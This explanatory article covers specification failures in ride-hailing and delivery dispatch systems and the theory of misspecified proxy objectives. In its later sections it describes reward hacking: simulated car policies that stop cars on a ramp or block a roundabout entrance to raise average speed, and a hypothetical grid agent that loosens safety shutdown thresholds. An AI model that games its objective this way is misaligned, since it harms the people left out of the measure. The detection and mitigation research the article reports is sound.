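# Specification failures in AI systems that run shared fleets for aggregate efficiency

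## How a fleet dispatch system works and what it is told to maximize

A dispatch system is software that assigns vehicles or couriers to requests. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber, Lyft and the Chinese firm DiDi use one, as do food-delivery companies and operators of robotaxis (driverless taxis). The same software often sets prices, pay and delivery deadlines, and chooses where idle vehicles go. Engineers build or train it to maximize or minimize some quantity, called the objective. The objective is usually a measure of aggregate efficiency, meaning a total or average over the whole fleet, such as trips completed, revenue or mean waiting time. A fleet can do well on such a measure while particular drivers, passengers or people outside the system end up worse off, because the measure doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. A specification failure occurs when software causes harm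 by pursuing its objective exactly as written, without any bug or breakdown.

### One request, step by step

When a rider enters a destination, the system forecasts how long a car will take to reach the rider and how long the trip will last. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes how Uber does this. A routing engine divides the road map into short segments, finds the best path and adds up the expected time on each segment. A neural network then predicts the difference between that sum and the time drivers actually take, since drivers make mistakes, choose other routes and look for parking. Its inputs include the time of day, the coordinates of the start and end points, current and past traffic speeds, and the type of trip. The objective at this step is to predict arrival times accurately. Hu and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by even a few percent is worth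 tens of millions of dollars a year, because so many later decisions depend on the forecast.

The rider's price is one of them. According to Uber's help page *My upfront fare was not honored*, the company calculates the fare from the expected time and distance, local traffic, and the number of riders and nearby drivers using the app at that moment.

Then comes matching. The obvious rule gives each rider the nearest free car as soon as the request arrives. Suppose two drivers are free and two riders ask for cars a few seconds apart, with these pickup times:

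| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver 2 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose rider 1 asks first and gets driver 1, who is 2 minutes away. Only driver 2 remains for rider 2, 10 minutes away, so the two riders wait 12 minutes in total. If the system holds both requests briefly and matches them together, it can send driver 2 to rider 1 and driver 1 to rider 2. The total drops to 7 minutes, but rider 1 waits 4 minutes instead of 2. Uber's public page *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates batch matching with similar numbers, in which waits of 2 and 9 minutes both become 4. Uber says the aim is a lower average wait for everyone. In its example, the average falls from 5.5 minutes to 4, although one rider's wait doubles.

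Mathematicians know this as an assignment problem. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, set out Lyft's version. Every possible pair of rider *i* and driver *j* gets a weight w(i,j), a number for how good the match is. The software then maximizes

Σ w(i,j) · a(i,j)

where a(i,j) is 1 if the two go together and 0 if they do not, and no rider or driver may appear in more than one pair. Lyft solves this every few seconds for all waiting riders and free drivers, with a standard technique such as the Hungarian method of 1955.

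The weights determine which match the software picks. Suppose each weight in the example is 15 minus the pickup time in minutes. Nearest-car matching scores 13 + 5 = 18 and joint matching scores 11 + 12 = 23, so the software picks the joint match. If the constant is 4 instead of 15, the best score comes from sending driver 1 to rider 1 and leaving rider 2 without a car. The constant sets how many extra minutes of pickup time one more served rider is worth.

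There is a good case for making rider 1 wait longer. A driver on a ten-minute pickup serves fewer riders per hour, so fewer cars are free and the next pickup takes even longer. Economists call this spiral the wild goose chase, and Azagirre and colleagues treat it as an ongoing risk for any ride-hailing platform. Rider 1 may well gain from batch matching on another day, but nothing in the objective ensures it.

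The chosen driver receives an offer with a sum attached. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists what goes into that sum: trip length and duration, pickup and dropoff points, surge pricing, traffic, how busy the destination is, how likely the driver is to get another trip there quickly, and past patterns of demand and earnings. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that Uber's spokesman did not answer when a reporter asked how the formula combines these factors. The objective used to set driver pay is therefore not public.

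The objective at this stage is a completed trip, but a match can still fall through. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at DiDi after a driver is offered a trip. The driver accepts or ignores the offer, either side may cancel afterwards, and the trip counts as complete only if neither cancels. DiDi logs each of these events and trains its next models on them.

After the dropoff the car is idle, and the system may suggest or order a move. In *RideSkill*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested one method in a simulator built from New York City trip records. Their program takes idle vehicles one at a time in random order, scores the nearby and busiest regions for each by expected demand, and sends the vehicle to the best one. It then lowers that region's demand figure before assigning the next vehicle, which keeps the whole fleet from going to the same region.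 They judged the method by how much it raised the platform's overall return compared with leaving the cars where they were.

### What a car is worth after the trip

A weight based only on pickup time leaves out where the trip takes the car. A trip to a suburb with few riders leaves the car idle afterward, while a trip to an airport short of cars puts it where it can soon pick up another rider. Dispatch systems therefore add an estimate of what a car will earn from its next position. They learn this estimate through reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

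At Lyft the estimate is a value function, V(s): the money an average driver in state *s*, meaning roughly a place and a time, can expect to earn over the following hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the case of two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, so the value of (Oakland, 7 a.m.) is $225. The weight of a match is then the extra earnings it brings:

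Δ = r + (1 − p) · (γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s))

Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* the chance of a cancellation, *d* the length of the trip, s′ the driver's state at the destination, and γ a discount factor that makes later money count for less. Without discounting or cancellations, a $30 fare to a place where V is $40 lower has a weight of minus $10, so the system prefers a $12 fare to a place of equal value, which has a weight of $12. After each match, the system moves its estimate for the starting point slightly toward the sum of the fare and the destination's value. Lyft's system does this continuously, so the values rise within hours when cars run short, as they did in Miami on New Year's Eve.

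Lyft tested the method in 2021 by switching it on and off across its cities. Requests that Lyft could not match with a driver fell by 13 percent, rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the company estimated the added revenue at more than $30 million a year. Lyft reports that drivers gained too, which is plausible because the weights are driver earnings. But the results are totals and rates for whole markets, with no breakdown by driver or neighborhood.

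DiDi's published system has more adjustable settings. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) computes the weight of each possible match as the probability that the trip completes, multiplied by a mix of three terms: the fare, plus the change in the car's future value, minus a penalty, which in the paper's tests was the pickup distance. The software matches cars to riders every two seconds. A computer search set each term's coefficient to maximize a target such as total driver income. The coefficient for pickup distance was between 0.002 and 0.004 in one city and between 0.22 and 0.55 in another. The paper attributes the difference to riders in the second city, who cancel more often when the car is far away. With an income target, then, a long pickup counts against a match mainly to the extent that it puts the fare at risk.

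In live tests across five cities, total driver income rose by a weighted average of 1.3 percent. It rose by 2 percent in one of the largest cities and fell by 0.7 percent in one of the smallest.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how learning supplies the long-run values in the DiDi system while a conventional optimizer still makes the matches. Uber uses a similar system in more than 400 cities, according to its engineering post *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. Its model gives idle time a reward of zero, so destinations where drivers tend to sit without work get lower values. Uber reports a 0.52 percent rise in driver earnings and 2.2 percent fewer rider cancellations, and it now uses the same values to match and reposition autonomous vehicles.

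The newest deployed system with a published description, DiDi's GenMatch (Liu and colleagues, August 2026), replaces three separate steps with a single neural network. In DiDi's older pipeline, one model predicted how driver and rider would behave, a hand-written formula turned the predictions into weights, and a solver made the matches. The new network uses 285 data fields (113 about the order, 140 about the driver, 32 about the pair). It picks pairs one at a time, and after each pick it rules out every other pair with the same rider or driver. It learns mainly by imitating past matches that ended in completed trips, and it also takes in the predicted behavior of both sides, pickup time, revenue and future value.

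In two-week live tests in three cities, the full network raised the completion ratio by 3.86 percent, the value of completed trips by 2.97 percent and driver income by 2.99 percent, and cut pickup time by 1.84 percent. A version that kept the old formula and solver and changed only the predictions cut pickup time by 4.85 percent and raised completions by 1.93 percent. The full network therefore completed more trips but reduced pickup time by less. Someone at DiDi may well have wanted that tradeoff, but because the network replaced the hand-written formula, engineers can no longer see in the code how much pickup time the system gives up for each extra completed trip.

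### Whose interests the objective counts

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not the objective includes those interests. The stakeholders in a ride-hailing fleet are riders, drivers, the company, other road users and the city. In food delivery, merchants are stakeholders too.

DoorDash, the American delivery company, shows how the counting works in practice. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback*, describe a layer on top of its dispatcher that adjusts one weight, the importance of fast delivery relative to batching several orders with one courier. For each store, a trained policy (the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation) multiplies that weight by a number from 0.8 to 1.2. The reward it learns from is

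−average of (α × delivery time + β × surplus courier time)

where delivery time runs from the order to the dropoff, and surplus courier time is whatever the courier spends beyond the direct trip from store to customer. In a two-week test over about 4,000 regions the share of batched orders rose by half a percentage point and courier time fell by 1.3 seconds per delivery, with no significant change in delivery time. Wu and colleagues call this a three-sided marketplace and name merchant congestion among the outcomes of dispatch. The reward has terms for two of the sides, and merchant congestion is not in it.

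Research systems look much the same. The reward in *RideGym* (2026), a standard test environment for ride-sharing algorithms, adds a fixed bonus per order to the platform's revenue, then subtracts the riders' travel time and detours.

| Stakeholder | What is at stake | Terms in these objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Riders and customers | Waiting, detours, cancellations | Pickup time (DiDi), delivery time (DoorDash), travel time and detours (*RideGym*) |
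| Drivers and couriers | Earnings, unpaid time | Driver earnings (Lyft), surplus courier time (DoorDash) |
| The company | Revenue, completed trips | Fares, trip value or completions at Lyft and DiDi and in *RideGym* |
| Merchants | Crowding at the counter | None |
| Other road users | Congestion | None |
| The city | Pollution, wear on roads | None |

Even when a stakeholder has its own term in the objective, that term may be there to benefit the company. *RideGym* justifies its rider terms by saying that satisfaction "may influence future platform retention". By that reasoning, a delay matters if it drives customers away, so riders with no other way to travel would count for less. DoorDash's courier term could be meant to benefit couriers or the company, since a saved minute spares the courier some effort and also lets the company deliver more with the same couriers.

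The empty rows at the bottom of the table are externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, assigns congestion, pollution and wear on infrastructure to regulators, which is reasonable if regulators address these costs.

### Proxies and three ways they go wrong

People want a city that is easy to get around, or a fair living from driving, but software can only optimize a number. Engineers therefore give it a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Every objective described so far is a proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds, using road traffic as its example.

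**Misweighting** occurs when the objective contains the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses hard acceleration as a proxy for emissions. If the objective penalizes hard acceleration too lightly, traffic moves quickly but pollutes too much. DiDi's weights on fare, future value and pickup distance could be wrong in the same way.

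An objective uses the **wrong measure** when it represents a goal with a quantity that can diverge from it. Pan and colleagues call this "ontological" misspecification. Congestion, for example, can be measured as long average commutes or low average speed. The two usually move together, but in one of the paper's simulations, a policy raised average speed by keeping cars from joining a highway. Pickup time could cause a similar problem in dispatch. DiDi measures it from the moment of assignment, so a system that minimized only this number could hold back each request until a car happened to be close. This would shorten the measured time but make the rider wait longer.

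A **scope error** occurs when the objective counts only some places, times or people. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways, because sensors everywhere would cost too much, may push congestion onto local streets. A delivery objective that leaves out merchants is another example.

These categories overlap. Leaving a consideration out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the same mistake can be called a scope error or an extreme misweighting. The labels are still useful because they point to different repairs: changing a weight, finding a better measure, or counting more people.

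All three definitions compare the proxy with something else. Pan and colleagues could make that comparison exactly, because they wrote the "true" objective for each simulation themselves. Nobody has done that for a real fleet, and riders, drivers, merchants, the company and the city would each write a different objective. A match that cuts total waiting from 12 minutes to 7 succeeds by the company's standard but fails by rider 1's, if all rider 1 wanted was the nearest car. A specification failure is therefore always a failure to meet someone's aims, and anyone who claims that one has occurred has to say whose. Some would still dispute that an outcome the company intended is a failure at all.

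## What a total or an average leaves out

In the two-driver example, the match with the shorter total wait made one rider wait twice as long. The same kind of trade can fall on a whole part of a city. Suppose a dispatch system can serve 100 riders in either of two ways:

| | 90 central riders | 10 outlying riders | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 minutes each | 25 minutes each | 5.2 minutes |
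| Plan B | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 5.5 minutes |

Software that minimizes the mean picks plan A over plan B. Under plan A, each of the 90 central riders saves 2 minutes and each of the 10 outlying riders loses 15. The savings total 180 minutes and the losses 150, so plan A saves 30 minutes overall.

Plan A is the right choice only if a minute of waiting matters equally regardless of who is waiting and how long they have already waited. If a minute on the outskirts counts more than 1.2 times as much as a minute in the center, plan B is better. The median and the 90th percentile, the wait that nine riders in ten do not exceed, also favor plan A, since both are 3 minutes under plan A and 5 under plan B. Plan B's advantage shows up only in a measure of the tenth of riders who wait longest.

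One defense of plan A is that if people moved between the two groups at random, everyone would wait less over a year and might choose it. This argument works fairly well for batch matching but badly for the outskirts, because the same people live there every day.

### Routing that minimizes total travel time

Traffic researchers have studied this problem on road networks, where they can prove how bad it gets. They compare two ways of spreading cars over the roads. In a **user equilibrium**, every driver takes the fastest route available, so all drivers making the same trip take equally long. In a **system optimum**, a planner assigns routes to minimize the sum of all travel times. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) studies this objective. The two differ because drivers choosing their own fastest route ignore the delay they add for everyone else on a busy road.

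This example is adapted from Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* (2002). A hundred drivers want to cross a town. A detour always takes 108 minutes. The direct road takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it, so 60 minutes if all 100 drivers use it. Left alone, they all take the direct road, since it is faster than the detour even when everyone uses it. A planner who minimizes total travel time sends ten of them on the detour. The other 90 now take 54 minutes, and the average falls from 60 minutes to 59.4. The ten on the detour take 108 minutes, twice as long as the others and 80 percent longer than if nobody had intervened.

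The planner sends only ten cars on the detour because sending another would not reduce total travel time. With 90 cars on the direct road, each driver spends 54 minutes there and adds about 0.6 minutes to everyone else's trip, or roughly another 54 minutes in all. Each car on the direct road therefore adds about 108 minutes to the total, the same as a car on the detour. Roughgarden calls the drivers on the detour "martyrs".

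The more steeply delays rise with traffic, the longer a martyr's trip can be. Roughgarden proved that if the travel time on each road is a polynomial in the amount of traffic, with degree at most *p* and no negative coefficients, then no driver's trip in the system optimum takes more than *p* + 1 times as long as in equilibrium. In the example *p* is 1, so the limit is 2. For *p* = 4 the limit is 5, and without any restriction on how delays rise there is no limit.

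Those are worst cases. To see what happens on realistic maps, Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, computed both patterns for seven road networks. Four were parts or all of Berlin, with demand taken from surveys of where people travel. The last two columns below give the extra travel time that the slowest 1 percent of drivers met or exceeded in the system optimum:

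| Network | Fall in total travel time | Compared with the fastest driver on the same trip | Compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 13% | 106% | 25% |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 9% | 56% | 20% |
| All of Berlin | 4% | 44% | 14% |
| Chicago | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| Winnipeg | 2% | 21% | 7% |

Among these five networks, the ones with the most total time to save also had the largest gaps between drivers. But the number of drivers who appear badly off depends heavily on the comparison. In Neukölln, 15.3 percent of drivers took over 10 percent longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, while only 4.6 percent took at least 10 percent longer than they would have in equilibrium. So most of the first group lost little or nothing relative to equilibrium. The figures come from a model that assumes steady traffic and drivers who all obey the planner, and the method is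 accurate only to within a few percent.

Jahn and colleagues proposed a cap on detours. In one version, the planner may use only routes that would take at most 2 percent longer than the shortest one at equilibrium traffic levels. In Neukölln, this kept about two thirds of the saving in total travel time and cut the share of drivers who took more than 10 percent longer than the fastest from 15.3 to 4.5 percent. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) argues that drivers can experience much larger gaps than the cap suggests, because it limits travel times under a reference traffic pattern, not under the traffic that the plan produces. This happened in Neukölln, where the slowest 1 percent of drivers took at least 30 percent longer than the fastest even under the 2 percent cap.

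A planner could also minimize the longest travel time instead of the total. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses proved that when delays rise linearly with traffic and all drivers make the same trip, this can give every driver the same travel time, with an average at most a third above the lowest possible. In the hundred-driver example, it adds an average of 0.6 minutes per driver.

The newest work in this line, *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure unfairness itself with an average. It divides the mean travel time by the fastest driver's time, whereas older measures divide the slowest driver's time by the fastest. The hundred-driver example scores 1.1 on the new measure and 2 on the old one. Su and colleagues argue that a single outlier can dominate worst-case measures, and they prove that a planner who caps the average measure gets a total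 travel time at least as low as one who sets the same cap on the worst case. But an average can again leave a few people much worse off than the rest, as it did in plan A.

All of these measures compare only people making the same trip. By these measures, plan A is perfectly fair, because waits are equal among central riders and equal among outlying riders. Someone who objects to plan A has to compare riders in different places and decide how much of the difference in their waits is unavoidable when serving distant addresses.

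Jahn and colleagues considered the pure system optimum unusable in practice, because route guidance can only recommend routes and few drivers would accept a long detour to benefit others. A company that runs its own robotaxis doesn't have this problem, because its cars follow whatever routes the software assigns. A passenger who dislikes the route can only complain or use another company next time.

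### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Dividing the waits fairly would still leave out everything except waiting. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens to the things an objective omits. A person, the principal, cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the principal's utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state *s*. The attributes compete for shared resources, expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The principal gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to push the proxy as high as possible.

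In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimization of the proxy settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. They point out that this need not be a bad result, since the floor may be tolerable.

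The second theorem says when it is bad. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimizing the proxy will eventually push the principal below that level if two conditions hold:

- The possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning roughly that they do not stretch off to infinity. Push the world far enough in any direction and it becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
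- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The loss can be arbitrarily large if the floors are low enough. This is true whichever attributes the principal included in the proxy, as long as at least one is missing, and whatever method the machine uses.

When the compactness condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. This result assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that each always uses at least some minimum of resources.

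### Courier rest as the omitted attribute

Consider a food-delivery fleet whose objective counts deliveries and omits couriers' rest. The shared resource is the couriers' time. Let the principal be a city that cares about customers and couriers alike, and suppose it values each hour moved from rest to delivering as follows, in made-up units:

| Hour moved | Gain from deliveries | Loss from lost rest | Net effect so far |
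|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 2nd | 7 | 4 | +9 |
| 3rd | 6 | 6 | +9 |
| 4th | 5 | 8 | +6 |
| 5th | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 6th | 3 | 12 | −9 |

The software counts only the second column, where every number is positive, so it keeps going. The city benefits for the first two hours, but by the fifth the whole gain has gone, and each hour after that makes things worse. The company's dashboard would not show the turning point, because deliveries rise throughout.

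The assumption about floors is the most doubtful one for real fleets. Couriers have to sleep, they can quit or log off, and laws can require breaks. If the law protected all but three of the hours in the table, the software would stop at +9, the best possible result. If it protected all but five, the city would end up where it started. A floor therefore limits the loss, but the software can still take everything above it, so a legal minimum meant as a safety net may become the amount of rest couriers normally get.

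Quitting works differently from a legal floor because it hurts the company too. Exhausted couriers refuse orders, have accidents or leave, and deliveries fall. Cutting rest then no longer frees anything that counts toward the objective, which breaks the model's assumption about shared resources, and software that has learned the connection between rest and deliveries will stop cutting. But it will stop only where further cuts would reduce deliveries, which may be well past the point a courier would choose, and could be far past it if many replacements are waiting to sign up. The software also has to detect this connection in its data. DoorDash's published test of its dispatch policy lasted two weeks, too short to capture a courier who quits after three months.

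Workers and merchants can leave a platform, but people who live on a street full of waiting cars cannot opt out, so the theorem probably applies better to harm to outsiders than to harm to workers.

Two other assumptions make the model too pessimistic for fleets. It assumes that every gain eventually requires a loss elsewhere, but real systems often have slack. In the two-driver example, joint matching cut the total wait without taking anything from merchants or other road users. The model also assumes that the machine optimizes the proxy as far as possible. DoorDash's learned policy can only adjust one weight within a narrow range, which limits both the harm and the good it can do.

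A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper objected more broadly that utility maximization is a poor model of how AI systems behave by default. This objection is weaker for dispatch software than for a chatbot, because a matching solver does compute the assignment with the highest score.

The model also has only one principal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, so the table shows a failure by the city's standard, but not necessarily by the company's.

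### Remedies and later results

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. Then any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. For the fleet, that would mean improving deliveries while keeping rest at its current level. But the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown, and they concede that nobody has a robust way to do this.

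The principal could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, because a machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. Regular revision works if the machine wastes nothing, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, and the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the principal checks. In the table, deliveries are at first worth more per hour than rest, so they belong in the proxy. By the third hour the two are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. The principal can combine both remedies by letting the machine trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step while holding the rest constant. This eventually leads to the best possible state.

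Both remedies require someone to measure rest. The surplus courier time in DoorDash's objective doesn't measure it, because that term penalizes pauses during a delivery and leaves out rest between deliveries.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note that the 2021 theorem covers only worlds with diminishing utility and rising opportunity costs, and they look for a proxy that is safe in any world. They call a proxy "hackable" if some change in behavior raises the proxy's score while lowering the true score. If a system may randomize its actions freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behavior exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two scores all behavior the same. This result is broader than the 2021 theorem but weaker, because it shows that a harmful change exists but not that the software will find it or that the harm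 is large.

With fewer options, leaving something out can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that decides which of three equally important rooms to clean. If the proxy includes the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice can score higher on the proxy while being truly worse. If it includes only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, for an omission to be harmless, the omitted items together have to matter less than any single included item. That condition is hard to meet for a dispatch objective that leaves out merchants, other road users and the city.

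Whether more optimization helps or hurts also depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that if these errors are rare compared with very good outcomes, the options with the highest proxy scores really are good, and selecting for ever higher scores stays useful. As they become more common, the top scores come increasingly from error, and further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. A fleet operator could look for this by checking the top-scoring plans by hand, since the errors would collect there.

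The most recent theorem is also the furthest from dispatch. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will produce a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. One condition is that the system can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. They argue that the amount of information needed would still be impractical if similar outcomes could share a value. Their example is an agent that is told to reduce outages on a power grid and loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. A dispatch system that can only match, price and reposition has far fewer ways to go wrong.

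Marklund and colleagues' other result, Goldilocks' Law, fits fleets better. It holds that even when the designer can convey very little, some proxy, optimized to some degree, does better than no optimization. The proof doesn't show how to find that degree. The narrow range DoorDash allows its policy is a practical guess at it, tested on delivery times and courier minutes but not on rest. The researchers also expect continually revising the objective to help, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, but they don't establish when that is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

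## A simulated fleet that blocks cars to raise average speed

Theorems about faulty proxies show that harm is possible, but not how software arrives at a harmful strategy. Pan and colleagues provide a concrete example. They trained simulated cars to keep traffic moving at a highway on-ramp, and the more capable versions did so by stopping on the ramp.

### The merge experiment

The cars drive in Flow, research software that adds self-driving cars to the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. A neural network drives the others. It chooses each car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind. The cars on the ramp have to join a much larger number already on the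 highway.

Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes and gentle acceleration. They trained the network on a proxy that replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars, then scored its driving on the original goal.

Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The highway cars no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

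Suppose ten cars merge smoothly and all drive at 20 meters per second. If one car instead stops on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 25, the average rises to 9 × 25 / 10 = 22.5, although the stopped car never arrives. Blocking scores higher than merging if the nine exceed about 22.2 meters per second, an 11 percent gain. With 100 cars and one stopped, the other 99 would need to gain only about 1 percent.

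This case differs from the earlier theorem about omitted attributes because the proxy does count the stopped car. But the car's speed can't count as less than zero, however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. On a one-kilometer stretch, ten cars at 20 meters per second take 50 seconds each, or 500 seconds in total. With the ramp blocked, the other nine cars take 40 seconds each, or 360 in total. Once the stopped car has waited 140 seconds, blocking the ramp no longer saves any time overall.

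Even average commute time can hide the problem if it covers only completed trips, because it would then fall from 50 seconds to 40 and stay there. The same can happen in dispatch. In the earlier example with two drivers and two riders, leaving rider 2 without a car cuts the average wait among riders who get a car from 3.5 minutes to 2.

### Four proxies and a sudden change

Average speed was one of four faulty traffic proxies that Pan and colleagues tested:

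| Proxy | Kind of error | Did it cause harm? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizes acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope error | Yes | Yes |

The sudden change came with increasing network size. At a certain size, the proxy score rose rapidly and the true score dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that it is hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. They tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five caused harm, and four produced a sudden change, three of those in traffic.

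It is a little odd that blocking requires a larger network, since even a tiny one can output "brake" every time. Size therefore probably affects whether a network learns to block during training, not whether it is able to. If so, a small network might still learn to block with longer or luckier training.

Pan and colleagues kept the neural network's size fixed and rounded the accelerations it chose to coarser or finer steps. Finer control also lowered the true score, while the proxy score stayed about the same.

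The researchers also tried to detect bad networks without using the true score. Their detectors compare an unknown network with a small trusted one and give it a higher alarm score the more its choices differ in the same situations. For the average-speed proxy, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. One of the researchers had labeled seven of the 23 test networks problematic. The three detectors gave a problematic network a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two of them reached 89 percent on a different road, where four lanes narrow to one, so a detector that works on one road may be nearly useless on another.

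### Blocking cars that nobody counts

A simulated roundabout had produced a similar result a few years earlier. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) used Flow to train two self-driving cars, each leading a short line of human-driven cars into the roundabout from a different entrance. The researchers wanted to reduce the average delay of all vehicles. The main part of their reward measured how close the cars came to a top speed of 15 meters per second.

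With that part alone, the policy blocked one entrance so that cars from the other could go extremely fast. Cars still waiting to enter the simulation had no recorded speed, so holding them back did not lower the average. This is a scope error, unlike the highway ramp case, where the average included the waiting car at zero speed.

The reward did discourage blocking more than a plain average would, because it squares each car's shortfall from the top speed before adding them up. If the top speed is 25 meters per second and merging slows all ten cars to 20, the squared shortfalls add up to 10 × 25 = 250. Stopping one car so the other nine can drive at 25 gives 625, so merging scores better. But with 26 cars, merging gives 650 and blocking still gives 625, so blocking scores better. Squaring also has no effect on cars left out of the sum.

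Jang and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting 1.5 points for every car at a standstill and another point for every car crawling at 0.3 meters per second or less. Since a policy could earn at most 1 point per time step, stopping even one car now led to a net loss. The penalties discouraged the blocking car from stopping, but the simulation still recorded no speed for the cars outside. A car moving at 0.4 meters per second would have avoided both penalties.

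With the penalties in place, the policy learned to slow one line of cars so that the other could merge ahead of it. Jang and colleagues then ran the policy on robotic cars in a 1:25 scale model city. The version they had trained with random noise cut the average travel time from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest from 24.0 to 18.7, but average speed fell from 0.26 to 0.23 meters per second. Anyone judging the policy by average speed would have rejected it, even though the cars got through sooner. The comparison used only three trials of the policy and one baseline run.

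### Staying close to ordinary driving

Penalizing cars for standing still works only if the designer has anticipated blocking. A more general approach starts from why average speed looked like a good measure. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. This stops being true when a car parks on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They choose a reference policy, which here is a network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. They then look at the situations and actions that occur under it, and compare the proxy reward R̃ with the true reward R for each. The proxy is *r*-correlated if

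E[ (R̃ − J̃) / σ̃ · (R − J) / σ ] = r > 0

where J̃ and J are the average proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and commute-based reward under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation, but across runs of the networks they were training. Both can be right because the correlation depends on how the cars are driven. An operator who checked average speed against records of ordinary traffic would see only the positive correlation and might conclude that average speed was a safe proxy.

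The remedy is to reward the proxy while penalizing any departure from the reference policy. Training then maximizes

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²

with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²). Here J(π, R̃) is the average proxy reward of the new policy π, and χ² measures how far its mix of situations and actions differs from the reference mix. To calculate χ², square each situation's share of time under the new policy, divide by its share under the reference policy, add up the results and subtract 1.

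Suppose a policy differs from human-like driving only in how often ramp cars stand still, which is 2 percent of the time under human-like driving. A policy that raises this to 9 percent has a √χ² of 0.5, and one that raises it to 72 percent has a √χ² of 5. If the correlation r is 0.6, then √(1 − r²) is 0.8, and the second policy's penalty is 0.8 × 5 = 4 standard deviations of the proxy. If blocking raises the proxy by only 3 standard deviations, the second policy scores lower in training than human-like driving.

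Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty limits the damage:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ̃ − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ]

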